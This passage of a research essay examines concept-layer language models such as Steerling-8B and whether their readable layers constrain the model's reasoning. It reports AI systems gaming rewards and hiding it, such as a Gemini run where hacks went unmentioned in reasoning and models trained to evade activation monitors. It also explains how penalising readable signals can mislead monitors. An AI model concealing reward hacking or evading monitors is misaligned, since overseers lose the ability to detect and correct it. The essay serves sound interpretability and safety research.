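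Even the low end of that range came sooner than they had expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. Astra's improvement was especially clear on sequential tasks, such as following a chain of references through a table.

Other companies are seeing similar gains. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words.

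Better prediction seems to improve a model's ability to reason without written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at this. Perplexity is the exponential of the average prediction error, so an error of 3 nats per token gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for this link. Some changes to the architecture also help. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that allows more serial steps before each token.

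If the link holds for models with a concept layer, a larger Steerling trained on more text should have better concept scores, but its backbone should also be able to work out more before it writes. The concept list could then cover a smaller share of the reasoning.

These tests measure only behaviour. When a model solves a 40-minute problem without writing out any steps, the work must have taken place in the backbone, but the score doesn't show what the intermediate results were or how long the model kept them. Suppose the answer is "27" and the concept list beside it shows "competition mathematics" and "whole numbers". Those names would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone check the solution. The lists at the question's tokens might show more, since the model may do some of the work there, but readers would have little reason to look at them.

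### Is any of it missing from the last hidden state?

None of these studies was designed to show that an intermediate result was absent from the last hidden state. The evidence that a model uses its intermediate results comes mainly from the interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The probes, concept decoders and text explanations mostly show what someone can recover from a middle layer, and the AISI tests show that models do substantial work without writing it out, but not where in the network they do it.

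A convincing test of absence would need more than one failed probe, because a better probe might succeed. Researchers would also have to specify which position the test covers, because "rabbit" might be missing from the last hidden state at the line break but present in the one just before the model writes the word. In that case, someone reading concept lists as the model writes would see the plan only when the model carries it out, rather than seven words early.

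None of the studies tested a model with a concept layer. Their results apply to such models only by analogy, but the analogy is fairly strong because Steerling-8B also has a transformer backbone. Concept training might make intermediate results easier to read in the concept layer, or it might only add labels for the passage's topic.

The Texas experiment would be a good way to find out. A researcher could give Steerling-8B the Dallas prompt, replace the middle-layer representation of Texas with that of California, and record the answer and the concept list. If the answer changed to "Sacramento" while activation fell for a Texas concept and rose for a California one, the list would reflect a step in the reasoning. If the answer changed but the list still showed "US cities" and "state government", it would omit the step that decided the answer. The test would require a library with concepts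 for individual states and a model able to answer the original question.

Another reason the couplet might turn out differently in Steerling-8B is that the model first fills in the positions it is most confident about. It could write "rabbit" at the end of the line before the words leading up to it. The plan would then appear as text, with its own concept list, while most of the line was still blank.

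## What happens when a readable layer is used in training?

A developer who finds "advertising" on the concept list of a kettle recommendation might train the model until the concept stops appearing. This would penalize a high "advertising" score on any text and reward a low one however the model produced it. Steerling-8B's own training instead rewards the concept layer for matching labels, so a high score is right on a promotional passage and wrong on a recipe. Training on labels can therefore make the layer's scores more accurate.

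### Two targets for one score

Let P be the probability the model assigns to the concept "advertising" in a passage labeled as containing it. The concept loss is −ln P, which is 0.11 when P is 0.9 and 2.30 when P is 0.1, so training on this loss pushes P up. A penalty of λP pushes P down. If the developer uses both, their sum is lowest at P = 1/λ for any λ above 1. With λ = 5, P would settle at 0.2 even for an obvious advertisement, provided that training can move P freely.

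A developer would more likely penalise the concept in the model's own answers, which nobody has labelled. Suppose 20 of every 100 kettle recommendations are biased, and the concept layer flags 90% of those. Suppose also that each biased answer adds one point to the model's score, because it leads to a sale, and each flag subtracts two.

| | Biased answers | Share flagged | Flags | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
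| Before training | 20 | 90% | 18 | −16 |
| Half as many biased answers | 10 | 90% | 9 | −8 |
| Same answers, half as likely to be flagged | 20 | 45% | 9 | +2 |

Both changes halve the number of flags, so someone watching only the flags would see the same improvement. But the total is higher when the flags drop and the bias stays, because biased answers still earn points for sales. Once the layer flags fewer than half of the biased answers, each additional biased answer raises the total on average, so training favours more of them. Without the points for sales, the two changes would score equally well, and the outcome would depend on which was easier to find in training.

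### The objection on LessWrong

In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the method that produced the output or on any technique they use to inspect that method. He warns that otherwise the model learns to defeat the technique, and developers lose their means of noticing misbehaviour when they most need it.

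A post about Steerling-8B on the forum LessWrong calls the model's concept loss "an obvious example" of the forbidden technique. It describes the concept layer as basically a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into a small number of active features, with an added loss that ties those features to labels. The poster invites corrections, but worries that the named concepts might not causally affect the model's decisions.

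Taken literally, the rule does forbid the concept loss. The loss trains the backbone on the same scores that people later use to inspect it. (Researchers usually fit a sparse autoencoder to a finished model, so it puts no pressure on the backbone at all.)

The reason behind the rule applies less well here. Ismail and colleagues take the labels from the training text, which is fixed before the model sees it. During pretraining the model isn't acting on anyone's behalf, and it can't reduce its concept loss by making a passage look more innocent than its labels indicate. If a passage is labelled as advertising, a low score for "advertising" raises the loss.

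The design also gives the named concepts a causal effect. Each concept contributes a term to the logit, so editing that term changes the output as long as the residual term stays fixed. This refutes the strongest version of the objection, that the concepts have no effect on the output, but it doesn't settle how much they matter in ordinary use.

The reply is weakest where the labels are wrong. If a web page promotes a kettle in the style of neutral advice and the annotator misses it, the page carries no "advertising" label. Ismail and colleagues regard a missing label as "unknown" rather than "negative", but the standard loss they describe compares the score with a yes-or-no label, so in practice a missing label counts as "no". The concept loss then lowers the page's "advertising" score, just as a penalty would, and the layer will probably learn to miss the same kinds of advertising as the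 annotator. This is a fault in the layer as a measuring instrument, but it isn't an incentive to conceal, because the model gains nothing from the promotion.

### If fine-tuning penalised a concept

The reply would no longer hold if a developer later fine-tuned the model to keep the values of certain concepts low. The training target would then depend on what the developer wanted to see, regardless of what the text contained.

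Steerling-8B's residual term makes the problem worse. Suppose fine-tuning penalised "ancient monuments" in the Colosseum example and changed only the small network that computes its activation, until the activation reached zero. The concept would disappear from the list, but the hidden state would stay the same. The residual term would therefore supply the concept's 3.6 points, so the logit for "Rome" would still be 6.0 and the model's behaviour would not change.

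A developer could notice this shift because concept contribution, the share of the total that passes through concepts, would fall from 0.87 to 0.27. But if fine-tuning moved the 3.6 points into the unknown concepts instead, concept contribution would stay at 0.87, because it counts known and unknown concepts together. To detect that change, the developer would have to track the known share separately, and this would show only that something had moved.

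Randomly dropping parts of the residual term during training would make the first kind of shift less likely, because the output head would predict less well without them. Removing the residual term would prevent that shift. The penalised information could still move into other concepts, including named ones, and cause the kind of leakage that already occurs without a penalty.

The penalty would damage the meaning of the list. Checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this, because the sum would still be exact and edits would still have their predicted effects.

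Suppressing a concept while the model is in use creates no such pressure. The weights don't change, so a developer can repeat the edit indefinitely without teaching the model to produce a different list. The reduction in harmful outputs that Adebayo reports came from edits of this kind, which Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes in more detail. The team suppressed selected concepts, and also copied the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that" onto harmful prompts. The copying replaced the whole answer, so its effect is little evidence that the team had identified the concepts behind the harm. The comparison with fine-tuning also used a different base model, a Llama, so any difference in results could partly reflect the models rather than the methods.

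### The Gemini 4 accident

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that penalises named concepts in a language model with a concept layer. The closest evidence comes from written reasoning, the text that many models produce before they answer. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

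Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall was in incriminating vocabulary, not in the number of hacks the model admitted to. Suppose there were 100 hacks at the start, and that hacks increased by the same 26% as the suspicious features. The model would then have mentioned 89 of the first 100 hacks and 80 of the later 126. Mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. On these assumptions, the model still mentioned most of its hacks but used far fewer incriminating words, so a monitor that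 counted those words would have been badly misled, and a careful reader somewhat less so.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the other run. The rise in hacking is harder to attribute, because models often learn more shortcuts as training continues. That run was also small and did not contribute to any production model, so its percentages illustrate the effect but don't give a good estimate of its usual size.

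Other accidents have had less visible results. OpenAI found that automated graders had seen the written reasoning in some training runs for models it had released. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss in monitors' ability to use the reasoning, though OpenAI can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, another name for written reasoning, and "RL" for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its attempts.) OpenAI still expects that enough training pressure on the reasoning would make it less useful to monitors.

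In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but cautions that a model could stop mentioning bad goals while its overall monitorability score stayed the same. An average over many ordinary tasks could easily miss a change that affects only the few cases a monitor is meant to catch.

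Anthropic has also accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that such accidents make later evidence harder to interpret. If a model behaves badly and its reasoning looks innocent, investigators may conclude that it made an honest mistake. The effect could also carry over to later models, because developers sometimes use one model's reasoning to start training the next.

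The effect of this training seems to depend on how strong the optimisation is. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues (2025) deliberately included a monitor of written reasoning in the reward. Light optimisation produced more capable and better aligned agents, but under heavier optimisation the agents kept hacking and stopped revealing it in their reasoning. Honest improvement under a mild penalty therefore gives a developer little reason to expect the same from a stronger one.

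### Why concept scores may respond differently

Madsen and colleagues argue that written reasoning is an unreliable explanation because training doesn't tie the text to the computation behind the answer. A fixed calculation produces a concept activation directly from the hidden state that determines the next token, so the model can't use a euphemism for a concept as it can in written reasoning. A developer can also test whether the "advertising" concept still activates on a collection of plain advertisements, while written reasoning has no equally simple test.

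Written reasoning is in one way more closely tied to the computation than the concept list is. A model that leaves out intermediate results can fail to solve a long problem, but removing "ancient monuments" from the list in the Colosseum example did not make the model's answer worse.

The training signal would probably be more precise too. A score for a whole piece of reasoning gives very little information about which words earned it. A penalty on a concept activation can send a gradient to every weight that influences the activation, including those in the small network that produces it. It could therefore change the reading much faster than Google's penalty changed the reasoning. The developer could prevent the easiest change by freezing that network, but the backbone could still learn to represent the same content in a way the frozen network doesn't detect.

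The Gemini figures show that penalising a readable signal during training can reduce the signal while the behaviour behind it continues or grows. Nothing in Steerling-8B's design prevents this, though the figures don't predict how a concept layer would respond.

### When a probe in the reward worked

An internal signal can remain usable after a model is trained against it. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, trained a model to hallucinate less, that is, to state fewer invented facts. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* reports that the reward came from a probe that read the hidden states of a frozen copy of the model, not those of the model in training. Hallucinations fell, and the result held up over billions of tokens of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which surprised the researchers.

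The frozen copy at least partly explains this success. Fine-tuning could not alter the hidden states that the probe read, so the model could improve its reward only by changing what it wrote. Goodfire acknowledges that naive versions, which train directly through the probe, teach the model to fool the probe. The essay describes the result only in general terms and comes from a company that sells this kind of work, but the mechanism is plausible.

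A developer could use the same method against advertising by running a frozen copy of Steerling-8B over the new model's answers and penalising those that activate its "advertising" concept. This would discourage openly promotional text, but the frozen copy would process only the words, so it might not detect a biased recommendation in neutral language. Hallucination is an easier target, probably because the frozen copy lacks the same facts as the new model and so represents the same statements as doubtful, whereas it would not contain a sales goal that the new model developed after the copy was made.

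Goodfire also reports a failure that is consistent with the table of kettle recommendations. Suppose a model learns math from solutions written in pirate style, and the developers want it to learn the math without the style. Removing the "pirate" direction from each training update fails, because training on the text still rewards the style and the model learns another way to represent it. Interfering with the internal signal works poorly while the rest of training still reinforces the behavior.

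In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) trained models to evade activation monitors. The models evaded some monitors but not others, so a developer can't assume either that a readable layer will withstand such training or that it will fail.

For this reason, Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and a different set for testing. With Steerling-8B, that might mean training on the concept layer and reserving a set of probes on the middle layers for testing. The separation is lost if the developers discard every version that fails the reserved test and retrain until one passes, because they are then selecting on that test as well, and a model that merely gives clean readings would pass as easily as an honest one.

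## Which designs would extend the constraint to earlier layers?

Several designs make more than a model's last layer readable, but each leaves some computation unreadable. We can fairly compare them by what that computation is and whether it could determine the output. In Steerling-8B, the unreadable computation is the whole backbone, and it does determine the output.

### A readable sum with unreadable weights

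The Backpack language model is an early design with a readable sum at the end. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Backpack Language Models*, give every token in the vocabulary 16 fixed vectors, called sense vectors, which come to represent different aspects of its use. One sense vector of "science" favours "fiction" as a continuation, another favours "replication", and another "settled". To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the tokens so far:

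o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α(ℓ, i, j) · C(x_j)_ℓ

Here C(x_j)_ℓ is sense ℓ of the token at position j, and α is a nonnegative weight. A linear output head turns the sum into logits.

A Backpack has no residual term, so everything that affects the next token has to arrive through its fixed sense vectors. This limit affects how well the model predicts text. In a small Backpack, perplexity was 38.6 with one sense per token and 24.1 with 64. Because the vectors are fixed, edits to them also carry over from one context to another. When Hewitt and colleagues changed the senses of "MacBook" to associate it with HP, the model wrote about the MacBook as an HP product.

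The weights come from an ordinary transformer with 124 million parameters, which reads the whole text and is as opaque as any other. For the Colosseum prompt, it could work out the city by any method, and a reader would see only that some sense of "Colosseum" had received a large weight. The transformer therefore determines the output, within the limits of what the available senses can express. The whole Backpack needed 170 million parameters to match the prediction error of the transformer alone, and it did worse on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%).

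Madsen and colleagues mention a newer related design, PRISM, which builds each prediction from a few learned prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. They note that such designs are all much smaller than Steerling-8B.

### Readable units at every layer

Codebook features put the readable units inside the backbone. *Codebook Features* (Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman, 2023) starts with trained transformers and inserts codebooks after the attention heads, the multilayer perceptrons or both, in every layer. A codebook is a list of vectors called codes, often thousands. It replaces a component's output with the sum of the k codes most similar to that output. Further training adapts the network to these replacements. A code is either on or off, so its strength can't carry extra information the way a concept activation of 0.6 or 0.9 can. People name the codes afterwards by looking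 at the text that activates them.

The researchers first tried this on artificial sequences that move between 100 hidden states. They found codes for individual states. When they swapped one state's codes for another's in the perceptron layers, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to the new state, which shows that the readable units took part in the calculation in this case.

On Wikipedia text, the same method made a 24-layer model noticeably worse.

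| Model | Prediction error | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| Same size, codebooks on attention, 64 codes active | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| Same size, codebooks on attention, 8 codes active | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| Same size, codebooks on perceptrons, 100 codes active | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |

With eight active codes per attention head, the larger model predicts about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. Tamkin and colleagues later interpreted this version. Its perceptrons have no codebooks, so they can add any vector to the hidden state, and computation that the codes don't capture could still determine the output.

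Codebooks on both components would leave much less unread, because everything the layers add to the hidden state would be a sum of codes. A reader with the full list of active codes would have every intermediate result, but not the calculation that leads from one to the next. On the artificial sequences, this version produced valid moves only 63.7% of the time with one active code per codebook, compared with 96.8% for the original network. It needed 128 active codes per codebook to get back to 95.8%, which would give the reader a much longer list. The codes' names can also be misleading: one code for fighting in children's stories activates on "the" but not on the word "quarrel" beside it.

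*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticises codebooks for slowing models down and altering the standard architecture. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) reduce the overhead by calculating the vectors instead of storing them. Their ParityTransformer derives each feature's vector from the feature's number, written in binary. Each entry in the vector depends on a chosen set of the binary digits. It is 1/√d if those digits contain an even number of 1s and −1/√d if they contain an odd number, where d is the size of the hidden state. Feature 6, for example, is 110 in binary, so an entry that depends on the first two digits is positive and an entry that depends on the last two is negative. With a suitable choice of digits, no two vectors have a dot product larger than 2/√d + 1/d, or about 0.045 for 2,048 dimensions, so the features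 interfere with each other very little.

These bottlenecks come before every perceptron, so each perceptron receives only a sum of selected features. Mack and colleagues estimate that a 1.3-billion-parameter model with these bottlenecks costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as an ordinary model of similar ability. It used 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the level an ordinary model reached with 3 billion tokens.

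Attention has no such bottleneck, and the full hidden state continues past each perceptron towards the output head. A brand preference could therefore travel from the question to the recommendation without passing through the selected features. The features' graded strengths could also leak information.

### Sparse connections throughout

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restrict the connections between units. They trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread one concept across hundreds of units.

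To find out how a model performs a task, the researchers look for the smallest circuit, the fewest units that can still do the task when every other unit is frozen at its average value. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same prediction error. Freezing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the model was using those units.

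One task is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit for this task has 12 units and 9 connections. Early in the network, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the current position, which raises the logit of the matching mark. A concept layer might show "quotation marks" here, but it wouldn't show any of these steps.

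The circuits also helped the researchers predict mistakes. Another model measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. A long list should dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues have not yet kept sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to reach frontier models.

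The restriction covers every weight in the network, but having few connections doesn't guarantee that people can understand them. The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, and each took about a day. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim automated part of this work in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). They set a single weight to zero, recorded where in a body of text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They counted a weight as explained only if the rule also worked on new text.

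By this standard, they could explain 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the OpenAI model and 9.6% from another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% from two ordinary models. About 85% of the sampled weights in the OpenAI model still have no short description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Unexplained weights could encode a sales goal that determines an answer, although a search for it would have far fewer connections to check than in an ordinary model.

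Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an ordinary model by training a sparse one beside it, with learned maps called bridges that translate hidden states between the two. When they changed how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. This result is preliminary, and the ordinary model may do things that the sparse one doesn't reproduce.

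### Separate stages

Another approach is to divide a system in two and let only text pass between the parts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) does this for image classification. An existing vision-language model, with no further training, writes several descriptions of each picture. A program replaces class names and broader category names with neutral words such as "the object". A text classifier then learns to identify the class from the descriptions alone.

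Separate training removes one cause of leakage. The classifier's errors don't update the describing model, so that model can't learn to encode hidden information that helps the classifier. The classifier also never receives the image. Cagliyan and colleagues contrast this with an earlier design, XBM, whose classifier receives the image's internal representation as well as a written explanation, so something in the image can affect the answer without appearing in the text. Despite the stricter separation, they report accuracy competitive with other concept models, and they find that editing a description changes the classification in predictable ways.

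They call the design leakage-free by construction. Only text reaches the classifier, but nobody can read how the describing model produced that text. Like the backbone of the bird classifier, the describing model could recognise a crow first and then derive the description from the species. Deleting the word "crow" from the description wouldn't undo this. The classifier is also a transformer, so a person can read everything it receives without knowing how it decides.

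One model might describe eight kettles without naming the brands, and another might choose among the descriptions. The second model couldn't act on a sales goal that only the first one had. This design constrains a whole stage of reasoning, which a final concept layer doesn't do. But the first model could still describe its preferred kettle more favourably.

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) divides the decision into steps by arranging the possible classes in a tree and giving each branching point its own small set of concepts. A picture might go from "animal" to "bird" to "crow", with beak shape used only to distinguish between birds. Apart from a learned correction, the probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, so 0.9 for "bird" and 0.8 for "crow" give 0.72. These models match the accuracy of an ordinary concept bottleneck with the same total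 number of concepts, but use fewer of them for each prediction. They also benefit less from random, meaningless concepts.

No step in the path uses the result of another, although the path looks like a chain of reasoning. A frozen image encoder turns the picture into one vector, and every branching point uses that same vector, so a computer can evaluate all of them at once. The encoder could have identified the crow before the first branch. The encoder also influences the tree's shape, because Wang and Paschke build the tree by grouping classes with similar vectors. The tree would constrain the reasoning more if each branching point received only the readable result of the one before, as the classifier in a caption model receives only text.

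### Telling a description from a constraint

Experiments could help determine how much a trained concept layer constrains a model, since the architecture alone doesn't settle this. The simplest would remove the residual term and the unknown concepts together and measure how much worse the model predicts. In the earlier Colosseum example, the known concepts contribute 4.2 to the logit for "Rome" and 1.6 to the logit for "Milan", so removing the other parts would shrink the lead of "Rome" from 5.5 to 2.6.

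If a whole model kept most of its accuracy using only its named concepts, those concepts would carry most of the information needed for the output. Guide Labs has tested removing the residual term, both before and after training, but appears not to have published results for the named concepts alone. A convincing experiment would also need a comparison model trained on shuffled labels, because image classifiers with meaningless concepts can be accurate too. A large drop in accuracy wouldn't be surprising, given how much the strictest minimal concept bottleneck lost.

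Researchers can also change a concept and compare the effect with a prediction. In Steerling-8B, the prediction has to be about something the arithmetic of a single logit doesn't already guarantee, such as whether a whole answer becomes correct.

*Interpretability without actionability* reports such a test on short medical cases, some of which described dangers needing urgent attention. For each case, the researchers picked the 20 concepts whose activations differed most between detected and missed dangers of that kind, and overwrote them. The table covers the 132 dangerous cases a doctor wrote for the study.

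| Change to the concepts | Missed dangers corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Selected concepts set to a high value seen in correct detections | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Editing the selected concepts did no better than editing random ones. Setting danger-related concepts to zero should make a model miss more dangers, but it also corrected some misses, which suggests that the edits mostly disturbed the answers. This counts against using these concepts to correct the model's medical judgement. It is weaker evidence about the layer as a whole, because the researchers chose concepts by correlation and a program classified the answers by keyword. The paper also describes the concept library as medical, although Atlas built it from general text.

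Image classifiers allow a cleaner version of this test because researchers know the true concept values. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), one existing design became less accurate when the true values replaced its predicted activations, a sign that it had been relying on leakage. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) also supplies wrong values. A model that bypasses its bottleneck should respond less to either substitution, so losing accuracy when the concepts are wrong suggests that the model is using them.

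### What steering tests

Guide Labs presents steering as a way to control Steerling-8B through its concepts. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, tested steering with 100 concepts on 20 prompts each. Steering raised an AI judge's average score for the concept's presence from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the score for text quality from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen attributes this control to the concept layer's linear structure, which allows changes "with predictable effects".

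But amplifying a concept involves much more than the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues give the operation as

h_t^(l) ← h_t^(l) + γe_c, for every layer l ≥ L_inj.

Here h_t^(l) is the hidden state at masked position t in layer l, e_c is the concept's vector scaled to length 1, γ is the strength, and L_inj is the layer where steering starts. If steering starts at layer 20 of 32, the program adds the vector 13 times, and later layers transform most of those additions through attention and non-linear steps. The exact split of the logits applies only after these transformations, so we can't use it to predict the overall effect of steering.

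Adding vectors to hidden states also steers ordinary models, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Their method has the advantage that nobody needs to estimate the vector after training. Still, the method's success doesn't show that the concept layer constrains the backbone.

The model learned to respond to these additions in short training phases with two extra losses. One rewarded the model for activating the added concept, and the other for giving more probability to words that are unusually common in passages with that concept. In a controlled comparison, this training raised the steering score from 1.088 to 1.189 with little effect on other abilities. It may well give the vectors a more stable role in earlier layers. But the experiment tested how the backbone responds to an added vector, and the backbone may not use that vector in ordinary operation.

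Suppression acts more directly on the output because, besides subtracting the vector in the backbone, it lowers the logits of words that the concept promotes. To separate the two effects, researchers could edit only the concept activations, keep the residual term fixed, and compare the resulting text with the full method's. If this edit alone worked nearly as well, the concept layer would account for more of the effect.

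### Looking behind the layer

These edits would not reveal information that the backbone uses but the list omits. To test for that, researchers could plant information in the backbone and check whether it appears in the concept layer. For example, they could train one copy of Steerling-8B to favour a brand of kettle, and another on the same texts with the brand names shuffled. They could then probe the middle layers to check whether the biased copy represents its preference, and swap one brand's representation for another's to check whether that preference determines the recommendation.

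The result would mean little unless the library had a concept, such as "advertising", that activated on plain advertisements. If that concept stayed inactive during the biased recommendations, the layer would have failed to show something that determined the answer. If it activated only in the biased copy, that would be good evidence that the list can reveal such a goal.

No published study seems to have probed the earlier layers of a concept-layer model. *Interpretability without actionability* probed those of Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary transformer. The probes distinguished dangerous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 98.2%, while the model's answers identified only 45% of the dangerous cases. The paper reports the difference as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. A useful next step would be to repeat the probing on Steerling-8B and compare the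 results with its concept activations.

Training matched models with and without the concept layer would test whether the layer changes how the backbone works, whereas planting a fact would test what the layer shows. Guide Labs has trained such matched models, in both left-to-right and diffusion versions, but its published comparison covers prediction error, not internal mechanisms. Adding the concept layer only slightly changed how error falls with computing power. By contrast, the ParityTransformer and the weight-sparse models, which restrict earlier layers, took many times more computing power to train. The concept layer's small effect on error is what we would expect if it hardly restricted the backbone, although a very efficient constraint could look the same.

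Researchers could search both members of each pair for the smallest circuit that performs the same task, as Gao and colleagues did with sparse and ordinary models. They could also compare the layers at which probes first detect the labelled concepts. Two ordinary models with different random starting weights will also differ, so the experiment needs several runs of each kind. If the concept layer consistently produced smaller circuits or made its concepts detectable earlier, training with it would have changed the backbone's computation. If the differences were no larger than those between ordinary runs, the layer would probably have had little effect on how the backbone works.
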